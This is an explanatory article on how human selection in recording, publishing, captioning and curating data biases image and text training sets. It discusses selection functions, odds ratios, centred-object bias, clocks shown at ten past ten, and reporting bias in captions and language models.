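# Human selection in training data: what it puts into AI models and what they can still learn about the physical world

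## How human selection changes a record of the world

Most machine-learning models that handle images, language or sound learn from records that people made, such as photographs, captions, articles, videos, logs of games and journeys, and laboratory notes. People rarely made these records to give a representative picture of the world. They photographed their dogs because they liked them, wrote down what seemed worth telling, and discarded or never noticed the rest. A collection of such records therefore differs from the world in ways that depend on what people can sense and what interests them.

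Selection bias arises when some units are more likely than others to be excluded from a sample. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) gives the example of a study of whether a training programme raises earnings. People with higher incomes report their incomes more often, so the estimate is wrong, and collecting more responses in the same way does not correct it. A collection of a billion photographs can be biased for the same reason. A heavily selected record still preserves some facts about the world unchanged but loses others entirely, and those losses limit what any model could learn from it about the physical world.

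### From the animal to the file

Before anyone chooses what to record, engineers have already settled what a camera or microphone can capture. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes these design choices. An ordinary colour photograph covers only wavelengths from about 380 to 780 nanometres, the band that human eyes detect. Lenses give a focus and depth of field that suit human viewers, people usually hold the camera at about eye level, and JPEG compression discards detail that viewers rarely miss. Sound equipment uses sample rates of 44.1 or 48 kHz, which suit the human ear. A rate of 44.1 kHz can carry frequencies only up to about 22 kHz, so it does not capture the hunting calls of most bats.

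Then someone has to take the picture. *Large-bodied birds are over-represented in unstructured citizen science data* (Callaghan, Poore and colleagues, 2021) splits this step in two for wild animals. An observer has to detect the animal and then get a photograph of it. The dog is easy to see and photograph, but the beetle under the refrigerator goes unnoticed, and someone who does see it may try to kill it instead of photographing it.

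People leave many of their photographs on their phones and choose to publish others, such as one in which their dog looks funny. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) points out that an image that is not online has no chance of being included in a dataset that researchers gather from the web.

People then describe what they have recorded, and they seldom state what they assume readers already know. A dog owner's caption will probably mention what the dog is doing and omit its four legs. On scientific platforms, describing an organism means identifying it, and the same features of an animal can affect both whether people report it and whether they identify it. In *Quantifying How Natural History Traits Contribute to Bias in Community Science Engagement*, Deitsch, Chuang and colleagues studied orb-weaving spiders on iNaturalist, a site where volunteers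 upload photographs of wild organisms and help one another name them. The Jorō spider, which is unusually large and bright for its group, received the most reports and the most identifications. It is also an invasive species, which gives people another reason to report it, so its size and colour may not fully explain the result.

Dataset builders make the final selection. According to Goldman and Tsotsos, they usually list classes, often fix a number of images for each, collect pictures through search engines or with their own cameras, and sort them into the classes. ImageNet, a large and widely used image collection, takes its classes from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English word meanings. Something without a class stays out, however many pictures of it exist. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that such decisions amount to supervision even when the model never sees a label, because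 an object in the centre of an image reflects a photographer's intention to frame it and a dataset creator's intention to include it.

### What people can see and what they care about

Selection at these stages reflects both perceptual and motivational priorities. Perceptual priorities concern what people can see, hear and notice, which depends on size, brightness, movement and nearness. Motivational priorities concern what people want, fear or use. Separating the two requires some independent knowledge of what was there to record, and biology has more of that knowledge than most fields.

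*Taxonomic bias in biodiversity data and societal preferences* (Troudet, Grandcolas and colleagues, 2017) examined the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, the largest open database of where and when people found living things. Of its roughly 650 million records, 53% were of birds, which make up 1% of the species in its catalogue. The median bird species had 371 records and the median insect species had 3. If people had recorded each class in proportion to its number of known species, insects would have had over 200 million more records. The gap has widened over the decades, mainly because bird records have accumulated faster than any others.

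Troudet and colleagues then tested two explanations for the bias. They used the number of web pages about a species to measure public interest, and the number of scientific publications to measure research activity. In most classes, species with more web pages had more records. The number of publications had no significant relation to the number of records in most classes. They conclude that society's preferences, rather than taxonomists' interests, drive the bias. This is plausible, but web pages are a weak measure of preference because they are human records too. A bird that is easy to see would gather both more web pages and more sightings even if nobody preferred it.

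Callaghan and colleagues compared two records of the same birds to find which traits make people favour some species over others. On iNaturalist, people upload whatever they like. On eBird, birdwatchers submit checklists and declare whether each list includes every species they could identify, which leaves less room for preference. The comparison covered 507 species in the contiguous United States, with 1.1 million observations from iNaturalist and 256 million from eBird. For each state, the researchers fitted a line relating the two counts on logarithmic scales, then looked for species with more iNaturalist observations than their eBird counts would predict. Large birds and birds that live in large groups were overrepresented on iNaturalist, and there was moderate evidence that common species were too. Colourful species showed no such excess, which counts against the idea that people simply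 photograph pretty birds.

The study attributes the pattern mainly to how easily people detect and photograph a bird. *Identifying engaging bird species and traits with community science observations* (Stoudt, Goldstein and de Valpine, 2022) treats the same two platforms as records of how people engage with different birds. The data alone can hardly decide between these interpretations, because a heron is easier to photograph than a wren and, to many people, more impressive. Birdwatchers also choose where and when to fill in a checklist, so the comparison is between two selected records, not between a record and the birds themselves.

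The same animals can also be under-represented in one kind of record and over-represented in another. *Taxonomic bias in biodiversity data and societal preferences* found that insects were the most under-represented class overall, and *Maximizing citizen scientists' contribution to automated species recognition* found the same in Norwegian data. But among volunteers' observations with photographs, the kind that can train software to recognise species, insects were the third most over-represented class. Butterflies and moths accounted for much of the excess, while flies remained scarce. *Revealing biases in insect observations* likewise reports that volunteers favour butterflies and moths and show no special interest in beetles. It attributes this partly to the charm of butterflies and moths and partly to light traps, which can yield hundreds of moth records in one night.

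### The selection function

The selection function s(x) combines all these stages into the probability that a thing or event x in the world ends up as a record in the training data. It is the probability that the sensor can register x, multiplied by the probabilities that x is then recorded, published, described and let through the filters, each given that x passed the stage before. If any of these probabilities is zero, s(x) is zero.

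If p_world(x) is the share of x in the world and p_data(x) its share in the data, then

p_data(x) = s(x) · p_world(x) / Z

where Z is the sum of s(x) · p_world(x) over every x. It is the fraction of the world that gets recorded at all, and dividing by it makes the shares add up to one.

Where s(x) is known and above zero, a statistician can undo the selection by dividing p_data(x) by s(x) and rescaling, which recovers p_world(x). In practice, this means giving each record a weight of 1/s(x), so that a beetle with one chance in a hundred of being in the data counts as a hundred beetles. The estimate then depends heavily on a few records with large weights, and those weights magnify any chance errors in them. Only the relative values of s(x) matter, so halving every probability would leave the corrected shares unchanged.

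Knowing s(x) is harder. Goldman and Tsotsos list what reweighting requires: outside information that fully determines each item's chance of inclusion, a chance above zero for every item, independence between inclusions, and a trustworthy sample in which someone has measured the outside information. They think web images fall far short of most of these requirements. They also argue that no one can estimate the size of the bias from the selected sample alone, and that a larger sample doesn't remove it. In one of their calculations, a researcher estimates a model's average accuracy by testing it on half of all possible images. If the correlation between an image's inclusion and the model's success on it is about 0.1, the estimate is no better than one from a random sample of 100 images. They write about testing models, but the algebra applies to any average over a selected collection.

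Coverage is the part of the world for which s(x) is above zero. Weights can't correct for what lies outside it, because there are no records to weight. Troudet and colleagues found that a database with hundreds of millions of entries had at least one record for only 35% of known insect species. Anything a model gets right about the other 65% has to come from an assumed regularity, such as that related species have similar bodies. Similarly, an ordinary photograph of a dog contains no infrared, but someone who knows that warm bodies radiate can say roughly what an infrared picture of it would look like. Lao points out that many useful assumptions of this kind come from geometry, motion and physical interaction, not from human preference. A correct assumption lets the model make accurate predictions outside the coverage, but the records inside it may not reveal when an assumption is wrong.

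Some relationships need no correction at all. Let x be the kind of animal and y the place where it is, and suppose that s depends on x only. Among the recorded animals of one kind, the proportion in place y is

p_data(y given x) = s(x) · p_world(x, y) / [s(x) · p_world(x)] = p_world(y given x)

because s(x) appears above and below the line and cancels. However rarely people photograph beetles, the few beetles in the data will be indoors about as often as beetles really are, so long as the place had no influence on the decision to photograph them.

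Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this condition is also necessary when only the selected data are available. They define a quantity as recoverable if it has the same value in any two worlds that satisfy the stated assumptions and produce the same selected data. The probability of y given x is recoverable exactly when selection is independent of y once x is known. Where the condition fails, no method and no amount of selected data will find the right value without further assumptions. Outside data can sometimes make the probability recoverable. If a third feature explains the connection between selection and y, it is enough to measure that feature in the selected records and learn its true distribution, given x, from a source free of selection, such as a census.

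### Dogs, beetles and the odds ratio

An invented example shows how differently common measures of association behave. Of 1,000 animals, 30 are dogs indoors, 10 are dogs outdoors, 100 are beetles indoors and 860 are beetles outdoors. People photograph half the dogs and 1% of the beetles.

Two measures describe how strongly "dog" and "indoors" go together. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the logarithm of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

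PMI = ln [ p(dog, indoors) / ( p(dog) · p(indoors) ) ]

The odds ratio is the odds of finding a dog indoors (30 to 10) divided by the odds of finding a beetle indoors (100 to 860), which gives (30 × 860) / (10 × 100) = 25.8.

| | World | Photographs, selection by animal only | Photographs, indoor beetles ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs indoors | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Dogs outdoors | 10 | 5 | 5 |
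| Beetles indoors | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| Beetles outdoors | 860 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Dogs' share of all animals | 4% | 68% | 52% |
| Share of beetles that are indoors | 10% | 10% | 54% |
| PMI of "dog" and "indoors" | 1.75 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Odds ratio | 25.8 | 25.8 | 2.58 |

Selection by animal alone raises dogs from 4% of the animals to about 68%, so the photographs would make a very inaccurate census. The PMI of "dog" with "kitchen" also falls, from 1.75 to 0.33, although the share of dogs that are in kitchens has not changed. It falls because the PMI of "dog" with anything cannot exceed the logarithm of one over the dogs' share of the animals. This limit drops as dogs become more common, and at 68% it is only 0.39.

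The odds ratio stays the same because photographing half the dogs halves both dog counts, photographing 1% of the beetles divides both beetle counts by 100, and these factors cancel. *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2011) identifies the two properties behind this. The odds ratio is symmetric between the features, and it does not depend on how common each feature is. Conditional probabilities are preserved in only one direction. Three quarters of the dogs are indoors both in the world and in the photographs, but the share of indoor animals that are dogs rises from 23% in the world to 94% in the photographs. The whole table can be corrected with one outside figure, the share of animals that are dogs. If a census puts that share at 4%, multiplying it by the photographs' correct 75% shows that 3% of all animals are dogs indoors.

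Suppose people find beetles in the house surprising and photograph indoor beetles ten times as often as before. The odds ratio in the photographs drops to 2.58, and more than half the photographed beetles are indoors. A quite different world would have produced the same counts. Suppose it has 1,900 animals, of which 30 are dogs indoors, 10 dogs outdoors, 1,000 beetles indoors and 860 beetles outdoors, and people photograph half the dogs and 1% of the beetles wherever they are. The counts are again 15, 5, 10 and 8.6, but in this world 2.58 is also the odds ratio among the animals themselves. A model that has only the photographs cannot tell whether more than half the beetles are indoors or people are just more likely to photograph the ones that are.

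Someone who knows the four selection probabilities can still correct the observed odds ratio. *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies* gives the standard correction, which medical researchers need when some patients never reach the hospital that supplies the data. The correction divides the observed odds ratio by the odds ratio of the selection probabilities. Here the selection odds ratio is (0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.10) = 0.1, so the corrected odds ratio is 2.58 / 0.1 = 25.8. When researchers do not know the probabilities, they try a plausible range and see how much the result changes. Nobody has such figures for every pair of features in web photographs.

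*Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* (2016) states as a general rule that the odds ratio cannot be recovered once selection depends on both features. This is slightly stricter than the arithmetic requires. If people also took twice as many pictures of every animal outdoors, selection would depend on both animal and place, but the extra factor would cancel like the others. The odds ratio changes only when the two influences fail to multiply, meaning that people photograph a particular combination more or less often than the product of the two separate effects would predict. The cautious rule is still right for a researcher who knows only that both features affect selection, because that is not enough to tell whether their effects multiply.

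The lasting damage to a record comes from selecting for combinations of things, and people are often interested in combinations. Dogs and surfboards are both ordinary, but people film a dog on a surfboard. Perception can also select for combinations, since a black beetle is easier to see on a white wall than on soil.

### Finding out what a model recovered

The argument so far concerns what the data determine. To learn what a particular model extracts from them, researchers need ways to look inside it. Most modern models represent each word, image or other item as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Training arranges these lists so that related items lie close together. In Ramidi and Scharp's example, "cat" is near "kitten" and far from "truck". They add that one well-known method for learning word embeddings amounts to compressing a table of which words tend to appear together. Distortions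 in how often people mention things together therefore directly affect the embeddings.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a given quantity, such as a city's latitude, from a larger model's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds on cities it was not trained on, that is evidence that the larger model contains the information in an accessible form, but it does not establish that the larger model uses it. Saying that a model has a world model is a stronger claim, because it means that the model internally represents the states of a system and the rules by which they change. Correct latitudes alone do not show this. Separately trained models often develop similar embeddings, and researchers disagree about whether the shared part comes from the world or from the people who recorded it.

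Failures need the same care, because a model can fail to learn something that its data contain. Lao describes DINO, a family of vision models that learn from images without labels. DINO's scores on ImageNet improve when the added training pictures show single, prominent objects, but drop when they show more general scenes. Lao attributes the drop to a training method that treats different crops of one image as views of the same thing, which is reasonable when a dog fills the frame but much less so in a crowded street. ImageNet also favours single objects, so the drop does not show that the models learned less about streets. Still, selection alone seems an unlikely explanation, since the more general pictures gave worse results.

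For any model that learns from human records, the question is which physical structure it recovered, which it missed, and whether selection caused the gaps. Selection is the cause if two different worlds would have left the same records, and a better learner would then need some further assumption to succeed. If another learner recovers the structure from the same records, the first learner is the cause. In an intermediate case, the records do determine the structure, but only through a few rare examples that most training methods fail to learn from.

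## Photographs on the web: subject, viewpoint and framing

A person who photographs a cup chooses the cup, where to stand, how to frame it and when to press the button. Photographer bias is the pattern these choices leave in a collection of images. Lao illustrates it with two Google image searches. The top results for tigers show them in a few standard poses in the middle of the frame, and many of the cups have their handles on the right. A cup's handle can point in any direction, so this pattern probably comes from the people who set up the pictures, most of whom are right-handed. Two searches are only an illustration, and the search engine's ranking may exaggerate the pattern. Still, a model that learns from such pictures without labels will learn that handles point right, and in that sense people have supervised it.

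### What people put in the frame

*REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that computes statistics about the contents of image collections. In COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes in which annotators have marked the objects, aeroplanes are usually large in the picture, because few of the photographs show them in the sky. People selected planes that were close, so the photographs give a wrong idea of how big a plane usually looks to someone on the ground. Wang and colleagues suggest searching for pictures that contain both an aeroplane and a kite, since the plane in those is more likely to be small. They also examined YFCC100M, a collection of about 100 million uploads to the photo-sharing site Flickr. It covers 196 countries, but they estimate that in around 47% of them visitors took most of the pictures. A model therefore learns how those countries look mainly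 from what tourists thought worth photographing.

Szabó and Horváth (2023), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, mapped the positions of objects in COCO and found them concentrated in the middle of the images and scarce near the edges. They attribute this to the human eye, which sees sharply only in a small central area, and to people's preference for centred subjects. Dataset builders can strengthen the bias by filtering images for attractiveness. Stability AI trained its image generator Stable Diffusion 2 (2022) on web images that met a minimum attractiveness score, assigned by a model trained on people's ratings. If people prefer centred subjects, such a filter will discard a larger share of the off-centre images.

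Szabó and Horváth tested whether centring affects a trained model's accuracy. They shifted each of 100 ImageNet pictures sideways or up and down until the object touched the border, and wrapped whatever left one side around to the other. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, scored 72.1% on the ordinary ImageNet test and 5% on these pictures. Two other networks fell from 70.8% to 7% and from 75.1% to 3%. Wrapping also puts a seam through the picture, but smaller shifts produce the same seam and hardly changed the answers.

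This is partly because of how these networks treat the border. Each layer of a convolutional network needs values for the area just outside the picture, and these are usually set to zero. A network trained only on objects in the middle never learns to recognise one next to those zeros. Szabó and Horváth showed this with handwritten digits pasted onto photographs. When networks were trained on central digits, their loss, the measure of error that training reduces, was over 16,000 times higher on digits near the edge. When they were trained on digits near the edge, their loss was less than twice as high on central ones.

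Retraining the classifiers on randomly shifted pictures raised accuracy at the border to between 61% and 66%. A network whose opposite edges join, and which therefore needs no zero padding, reached 65% to 68% there without any shifted training pictures. But the test favours this network, because the shifted test pictures wrap around, and to a network with joined edges a wrapped picture is almost the same as the original. A real photograph of a dog at the edge of the frame does not wrap around, so the result is only weak evidence that the fault lay with the learner and that centred photographs were good enough.

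Viewpoint and background are harder to vary after a photograph has been taken, so Barbu, Mayo and colleagues varied them during shooting. For *ObjectNet* (2019), they paid people to photograph household objects at home, with randomised instructions about how to turn the object, which room to put it in and where to hold the camera. The pictures include chairs lying on their backs and other views that few people would bother to record. Recognition models of the time scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these pictures than on ImageNet. Later models trained on hundreds of millions of web images closed much of the gap, so the web did contain some unusual views, though they were rare.

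### Why two crops need one centred object

The photographer's choice matters most to methods that use no labels at all. In contrastive training, a program cuts two random crops from one picture and the network turns each into an embedding. The network then adjusts itself to reduce

loss = −ln [ exp(sim(a, b)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(a, k)/τ) ]

where a and b are the embeddings of the two crops, k runs over b and the crops of other pictures, sim measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates near from far. The loss is small when a is close to b and far from everything else. The network is therefore learning to treat two crops of one picture as the same thing and crops of different pictures as different things.

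Training a network to give two crops of the same photograph similar embeddings works very well when a dog fills the frame. One crop may show the head and the other the hind legs, and the network learns that they belong together. But if a street scene contains five things of equal size and each crop catches one at random, the two crops show the same thing only one time in five. The other four times, training pulls together the embeddings of different things, such as a bus and a dog. The crops do share the street, so the network can still learn which things appear together, but it gets poor guidance on where one thing ends and another begins. A photographer who centres one object therefore gives the network much of the information that a label would. Lao adds that some pictures, such as microscope images and medical scans, may have no dominant object to centre.

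Lao attributes the fall in DINO's ImageNet scores to the assumption that each picture has one central object. DINO does not compare crops with other pictures, but it still requires crops of one picture to match. Since ImageNet also favours single objects, a fairer test needs a task without a central subject. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues included such a task in *DINOv2* (2023), where they trained the same kind of model on curated pictures and on uncurated web pictures. The uncurated pictures gave lower scores on ImageNet but slightly higher ones when the model had to label every part of an ordinary scene. Part of the fall therefore seems to come from the test. Lao's explanation holds for recognising single objects, but it is much less certain that general pictures make vision worse overall.

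Video from a camera on a child's head comes closer to a record that nobody framed. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024), Orhan and Lake trained models on 200 hours of such video from a single child. The models learned broad categories of things without labels, and the best reached, on average, about 70% of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet. These results show that a model can learn quite a lot without composed pictures. The models were also less focused on objects than models trained on all of ImageNet. That is consistent with photographers supplying some of that focus, although the two sets of training data differ in much more than framing. Human attention still shapes the video, because children turn their heads towards what interests them and hold toys close to their faces.

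### Guessing where a picture came from

If image collections reflect their makers' habits, a model might be able to tell them apart. Torralba and Efros tested this in 2011 with a game called Name That Dataset, recounted in *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026). They trained a simple classifier on basic descriptions of shape and texture in pictures from 12 collections. It identified a picture's source far more often than the one time in twelve expected from guessing. They attributed this to differences in scene content, photographic style and framing.

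In the following decade, researchers built much larger and more varied collections, partly to reduce such bias. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three of them: YFCC100M, the captioned web images of CC, and DataComp, which draws on a general crawl of the web. They trained a network on a million pictures from each and tested it on 10,000 new ones from each. It identified the correct source 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He drew three random samples from a single collection and trained a network to tell them apart. It did no better than chance on new pictures, so the original result cannot come from memorising individual images.

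The researchers who played the game mentioned people and scenery as signs of YFCC100M, and products and white backgrounds as signs of DataComp. Liu and He also trained a network to fill in hidden parts of pictures, without any information about where the pictures came from. A probe could identify a picture's source from the network's internal numbers with 78.4% accuracy, so the network had still learned differences between the collections.

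Saleknia and Sabokrou object that much of this is unrelated to what the pictures show. Each collection has its own typical image sizes, and shrinking images to one size leaves faint traces of the original size. Networks could identify the source even when the images were computer-generated patterns that depicted nothing. Liu and He had tried to rule out such traces by adding noise, blurring the images or reducing their resolution, and accuracy stayed between 68% and 81%. Saleknia and Sabokrou reply that traces of resizing survive this treatment. They add that a network with only 7,000 adjustable numbers reached 72.4%, far above the human average, which is odd if the task requires understanding content. When they grouped the pictures by their DINOv2 embeddings, without using the sources, the groups matched the sources hardly better than chance.

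This is a strong reason not to read 84.7% as a measure of how much people's choices differ. However, the grouping method probably understates how much they differ, because it finds the largest differences among pictures, such as that between animals and buildings, and these occur in every collection. DINOv2 also learns to give the same embedding to a close-up and a wide shot, so it discards much of the framing that distinguishes one photographer's habits from another's.

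The game only compares collections with one another. If photographers everywhere put their subjects in the middle, a classifier can't use that to tell the collections apart. It could therefore score at chance even if all the collections shared a severe photographer bias.

### Watches at ten past ten

Clocks allow a more direct comparison with the world, because anyone can work out how often a clock shows a given time. Watch advertisements have mostly shown 10:10 since the 1950s, but in the 1920s and 1930s they nearly always showed 8:20 (Karim, Lützenkirchen and colleagues, 2017, *Why Is 10 Past 10 the Default Setting for Clocks and Watches*). Both settings are symmetrical and leave the maker's logo visible, but 10:10 looks like a smile and 8:20 like a frown. Karim and colleagues showed 46 people photographs of twenty watches, each set to 10:10, 11:30 and 8:20. The participants reported more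 pleasure at 10:10 than at either other time, and none noticed that the watches kept showing the same three times. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that hands pointing upwards may be pleasing for reasons unrelated to faces.

Advertisers set a watch's hands to ten past ten before photographing it, so they arrange the subject as well as select it. The effect on the data is the same as if people had photographed watches at all hours and kept only the pictures taken at ten past ten.

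Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, tested 52 image generators in October 2026 by asking each for three identical wristwatches, wall clocks or alarm clocks in a row. When the request named no time, 72% of the dials showed 10:10, and all three did in 67% of the images. Cazzaniga counted a dial as 10:10 if its minute hand stood between 6 and 14 minutes and its hour hand was near the 10. A working clock is in that position for 8 of every 720 minutes, or 1.1% of the time. If the generators reproduced the proportions in their training pictures, a clock at 10:10 would have to be over 200 times as likely to enter the data as a clock at any other time. The true ratio may be smaller, since a generator can exaggerate the most common position. Cazzaniga did not examine any training data, so the link to advertisements is an inference, though a very plausible one.

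A clock's gears link the positions of its two hands. At m minutes past hour h, the minute hand stands at 6m degrees clockwise from 12 and the hour hand at 30h + m/2 degrees. A collection in which every clock showed 10:10 would contain only one pair of angles, 60° and 305°, and countless rules fit a single pair. Photographs showing even a few other times would greatly narrow the possible rules for a learner that assumed a simple, regular mechanism. To draw a requested time, an image generator also has to match the words for that time to the angles, and few captions mention the time a clock shows.

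Cazzaniga then asked 20 current generators for clocks at 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. With the times in digits, all three clocks were right in 34% of the images. Describing the position of each hand in words did no better, at 30%. When Cazzaniga attached a plain drawing of the three dials, the figure rose to 75% for the 18 generators that accept one. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Generator | Dials at 10:10 when no time was requested | Images fully correct, times in digits | Images fully correct, drawing attached |
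|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Seedream 5 Pro defaults to 10:10, as advertisers do, but can still draw any of the requested times, so a biased default does not mean that a model failed to learn how the hands move. Ideogram 4.5 rarely defaults to 10:10 but never got all three times right when they were given in digits, so the default can't be the only cause of failure. In an earlier trial, some generators printed the requested time on the dial, for example in the date window, but left the hands at 10:10, so they had evidently processed the request without converting it into hand angles.

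These figures depend on AI models' readings of the dials. The two main models agreed on 96% of the dials, but Cazzaniga had not yet had people check a sample of the matching readings. The drawing also made some of the clocks plainer and perhaps easier to draw.

Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, tested whether better data would cure the problem. They started from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which, like three other older generators in their study, drew both hands within 6° of the requested time in fewer than 1% of images. They then made 10,406 pictures of clocks covering 712 of the 720 possible times, to the minute, with 10:10 if anything under-represented. After further training on these pictures with the time given in words, the model's accuracy was still below 1%. They then supplied the angle of each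 hand as its sine and cosine, and trained the model to link each pair of numbers to the correct hand. Accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on which automatic reader judged the clocks.

Removing the selection was therefore not enough for this model, which also needed the time in a form it could use. The further training changed only a small part of the network and left its text-reading part untouched, so a larger or more thoroughly trained model might succeed when the time is given in words. The best generators in Cazzaniga's test do, but their developers may have trained them on additional clocks, so their success doesn't prove that ordinary web photographs suffice.

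Güzelant and colleagues found the same weakness with food. When they asked for a given fraction of a pizza or pie, the older generators tended to produce a whole one or a conventional slice, and the amount they drew barely correlated with the amount requested. Their own method came within a tenth of the requested fraction in 84.9% of cases, even for fractions missing from its training pictures. People seldom photograph 40% of a pizza, but the geometry of a circle lets a suitable model draw fractions it hasn't seen.

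### When the bias helps

Designers of vision systems have long made deliberate use of photographers' habits. Borji, Cheng and colleagues (2014), in *Salient Object Detection*, survey programs that find the most eye-catching object in a picture. Many assume that the object lies near the centre, and some treat a narrow strip along the border as background from the start. These rules work because photographers tend to centre their subjects, not because of how objects are arranged in the world.

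Lao discusses the more general reply that a model should exploit such regularities whenever they also hold where the model will be used. Someone who points a phone at a mushroom to learn its name will centre the mushroom, just as the people who supplied the training pictures did. The selection in training then matches the selection in use, and correcting the data to better represent the world as a whole could make the model worse at its job. The classifiers that Szabó and Horváth retrained on shifted pictures lost between four and six percentage points on ordinary ones. Giving up a useful assumption may have caused the loss, although Szabó and Horváth suspect that the shifting caused it, because it sometimes cut objects in half. Lao accepts the reply and asks only that researchers state which regularities their methods depend on.

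The reply fails where nobody aims the camera at the thing that matters. In Szabó and Horváth's example, the object a self-driving car is about to hit may be at the edge of the picture. The reply also fails when a user wants a different picture from the one photographers usually wanted. A generator that draws every watch at ten past ten suits an advertiser, but it can't give a teacher clock faces showing twelve different times for a lesson on telling the time.

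## Captions: what people leave unsaid

People who publish a photograph select again when they caption it, because they mention only some of what it shows. This produces reporting bias, the gap between how often something is true and how often people say it. Researchers measured it in ordinary prose before they looked for it in captions.

### Murder, breathing and bananas

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) compares how often phrases appear in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appears 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. Adding "inhaled" and "exhaled" brings the total for breathing to only about 1.9 million. "Was late" is 15 times as common as "was on time". Motorcycles in the United States crashed about once every 122,000 miles in 2006 and aeroplanes about once every 80 million miles, yet plane crashes appear in the text more than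 twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

Part of the explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation as cooperative and guided by a few tacit maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), say only what they have evidence for (quality), keep to what matters (relevance) and be clear and brief (manner). Someone who hears "a yellow pencil" may wonder why the speaker mentioned the colour, so people tend to mention it only when it is unusual, such as blue. Gordon and Van Durme add that people also talk about what interests them, even when it is unsurprising. Reports of a forest fire, for example, cover the houses it destroyed but seldom the chipmunks it killed.

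In the best-known example, *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) found "green banana" more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. This could happen even if most bananas were yellow. Suppose people write about 1,000 bananas, 900 yellow and 100 green, and mention the colour of 1% of the yellow ones and 39% of the green ones. The text then contains "yellow banana" 9 times, "green banana" 39 times and plain "banana" 952 times. Anyone who counts only the colour words will conclude that about four in five bananas are green.

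As with the photographed beetles, the counts alone are not enough to recover the true proportions, but someone who also knows the two rates of mention can work them out. They can also calculate that a banana captioned only as "banana" is yellow with a probability of 891/952, or 94%, so the missing adjective is evidence of the banana's color.

Even without those rates, a model could learn facts that people almost never state by picking up clues in sentences that reveal what a speaker takes for granted. Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Hardly anyone would remark that a tree had no branches unless trees usually had them.

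### How language models coped

Early language models made limited use of these clues. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, compared the scores that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave various actions with published statistics on how often people perform them. The models did better than raw word counts on some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, but worse on breathing, and they overestimated the frequency of rare events such as dying. Overall, all three models were further from the real frequencies than the word counts were. Shwartz and Choi also tried to use the clue of the unbroken glass. They had models choose the more plausible of two outcomes, partly by scoring sentences in which the expected outcome did not happen. This usually lowered accuracy because the models were insensitive to negation.

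Paik and colleagues asked people how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. For objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, choosing the colour word that most often preceded the object's name in books gave the right answer 43.9% of the time. The best text-only model, RoBERTa, was right 42.9% of the time. The models' rankings of colours also agreed more closely with the text than with people's judgements. Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits what a model can learn from text alone.

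A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues gave the same test to much larger models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). They put five example answers in each prompt. The accuracy of Google's PaLM on single-colour objects was 53.0% with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), 73.2% with 62 billion and 80.8% with 540 billion. The largest GPT-3 reached 82.3%. As PaLM grew, its answers agreed more with people and slightly less with the word counts.

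Different sizes of one model generally train on the same text, so the smaller versions of PaLM missed something that their data contained. The limit that Paik and colleagues found therefore came mostly from the models rather than their data, at least for colour. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the large models may have remembered longer passages that state an object's colour, which counts of two- and three-word phrases would not include, but in that case the information was still in the training data.

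### Four things that captions omit

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue that captions have a reporting bias that larger vision-language models, which train on images together with text, do not overcome. They set colour aside as an easy case because black shoes and a black horse share a visible property, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other. "Before" is harder to learn this way because a scene before a game looks nothing like a scene before an exam.

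They used Grice's maxims and related work in linguistics to predict four omissions. The first is spatial relations. People write "a cat and a dog" because "a cat to the left of a dog" suggests that the position matters and leaves it unclear whose left the writer means. They do mention position when one thing is a natural landmark for another, as in "a poster above a bed". People also omit exact numbers, because "a group of cats" takes less effort than "six cats" and few readers need the figure. Negation is rare because nobody has a reason to report that a picture of a dog and a cat contains no parrots. Finally, people leave out what happened before or after the moment in the picture. If a boy is throwing a ball, it is too obvious to mention that the ball will come down, and any less obvious outcome would be a guess.

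Kamath and colleagues looked for these kinds of information in LAION, a collection of about two billion web images with the descriptive text that website authors attached. They searched the text for "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of", for "before" and "after", for the numbers from two to ten, and for "not" and its contraction. For each kind, they then read 100 matching captions to see whether the caption used the word in the intended sense ("jeans under $25" did not count as a spatial relation) and whether the image showed what the caption described.

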